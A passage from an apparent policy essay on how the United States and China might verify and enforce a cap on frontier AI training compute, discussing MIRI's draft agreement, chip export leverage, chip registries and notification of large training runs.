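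MIRI's 2025 report on verification mechanisms reaches a similar conclusion about the technology, but suggests a substitute. Where the ideal device does not exist, more access, such as in-person inspections of data centres, can often do its job. This makes a limit possible sooner, but it brings back the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified. Inspectors inside an American data centre might learn how its models work, and inspectors inside a Chinese one might learn how few good chips it has. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, the missing devices could verify one narrow fact, such as whether a run exceeded the cap, without revealing the rest.

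MIRI also published a draft agreement in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips under supervision. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

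The cluster threshold is very low so that unsupervised clusters cannot easily break the cap. At 35% use, 16 H100s would need more than five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but 1,000 could do it in 33 days while drawing about 1.5 megawatts. Inspectors could not find a site that small from the air, so the plan depends on tracking the chips themselves.

The draft's cap is also well below the compute used to train current models. DeepSeek-V3.2 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the cap would stop even developers with few chips from training another model of that size, though people could go on using existing models. MIRI's researchers think that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that better training methods could undermine it. They are clearly right that the political will does not exist, since neither government has publicly accepted even a cap a thousand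 times higher.

### What chip suppliers could add

Export controls cannot limit development by themselves, but they could strengthen an agreement that does by giving governments a benefit for joining that they would lose by cheating. Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring a cheat shows how much difference this might make. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that a successful cheat gains 15 and gives up 0.5 to work in secret. The table shows how likely a rival must be to detect secret work before it succeeds in order to deter it, first when the deal is worth 4 to the cheat and then when continued access to chips raises its value to 8.

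| Chance that a period of secret work succeeds | Detection needed, deal worth 4 | Detection needed, deal worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 3% |
| 20% | 53% | 14% |
| 30% | 100% | 29% |
| 40% | Impossible | 48% |

Better training methods move a cheating state down the table, to a higher chance of success, because it needs a smaller secret cluster. If the deal is worth 4, monitoring must be perfect when secret work has a 30% chance of success, and no monitoring is enough when the chance is higher. Doubling the deal's value makes modest monitoring sufficient again. The numbers are invented, but a chip supply that a state would lose by cheating clearly offsets some weakness in inspections.

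Focusing on suppliers also reduces the number of parties to watch. A handful of companies make the essential machines and memory, and TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. Their records, and those of the licensing authorities, show who received what. By May 2026 Washington had approved nearly 900,000 chips for China, enough for nine simultaneous runs of 10²⁷ FLOP if all of them matched the chips in the worked example. A chip registry could start from such records, although approved chips may not have been delivered.

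Finally, refusing to sell could hold back countries that stay outside an agreement. Trump said that he and Xi could settle guardrails between them because "there really is no third place". That is roughly true of the frontier today, but more countries will be able to reach any fixed level of capability as the compute it requires falls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group supports the NPT by restricting nuclear exports, but AI export controls have no limit on AI development to support.

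The weakness of this leverage is that it works in one direction. Washington could cut off China's chips, but China could not cut off chips to an American company that exceeded the cap. The Iran deal had the same weakness. China could, however, withhold some minerals. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. The two governments could agree to keep chips and minerals flowing while both kept to the limit, and to let either stop its exports after a breach.

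The United States and China would have to keep their bargain on limiting frontier AI separate from their trade dispute, which would be difficult. If China withheld minerals because of a tariff, nobody could tell whether the United States still had a reason to respect the limit.

### How refusing chips can work against a limit

The strongest objection to using chips as leverage is that the United States has already used much of that leverage. China has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chips, as Bessent noted in November. Trump said of chip sales in general, "And if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." A threat to stop selling chips has little force if China no longer wants them. Ending service on ASML's machines, or cutting off Japanese parts and coatings, would hurt China much more, but that threat will also weaken as Chinese substitutes arrive.

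American sales records also leave out the chips that China makes for itself. Feith's lowest estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 was 62,000 B300-equivalents, and a B300 does at least twice as many calculations per second as the chips in the worked example. The chips Huawei makes in one year could therefore complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under a year, so a registry without them would miss enough computing power to break the cap.

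Inspectors could still count Chinese chips at the factory, since only a few plants can make advanced ones. But they would need China's consent, and controls make China less likely to give it, because Washington could use an accurate count to see how well the controls were working and where to tighten them. Coe and Vaynman would expect Beijing to refuse for that reason alone.

Timing adds to the distrust. Washington released its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. That may be true of a promise that requires little of either army, but a limit on training would require both countries to give up a great deal, and China would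 have good reason to ask whether its purpose was safety or American advantage.

The missile regime's record suggests that a limit on frontier AI would need, among other things, an offer of something in return. Brazil bargained because Washington offered to relax its embargo in exchange for a specific step. Washington has not said what limit on Chinese AI development would end the chip controls, and it has not offered to limit its own companies in exchange. Until that changes, China can improve its position only by building more chips.

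### Starting with notice

Neither government is ready for a cap, but they could start by telling each other about large training runs. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to give notice before launching long-range missiles, which didn't restrict either side's missiles but made a surprise less likely. For AI, each government would require its developers to report any run above, say, 10²⁶ FLOP, with its location and expected length, and would give the other government an agreed summary. Triolo's reporting system for incidents would provide most of what this requires.

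Giving notice of a run would reveal much less than an inspection, because little about a run's methods can be inferred from its size. It would also give both governments practice in defining a run. For example, they would have to decide whether to count experiments, or the compute used when a larger model generates training data for a smaller one. A cap would need the same definitions, and governments may find them easier to agree on before any cap is in force.

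The specialists VOA interviewed did not expect much more than this. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and how it can reduce them within its own system. If the two governments did go further, the 1958 moratorium suggests that they should agree, before announcing any cap, on how much preparation each may do while it lasts. For AI, that means agreeing how many chips each side may gather in one place and how much notice it must give before using them for a forbidden run.
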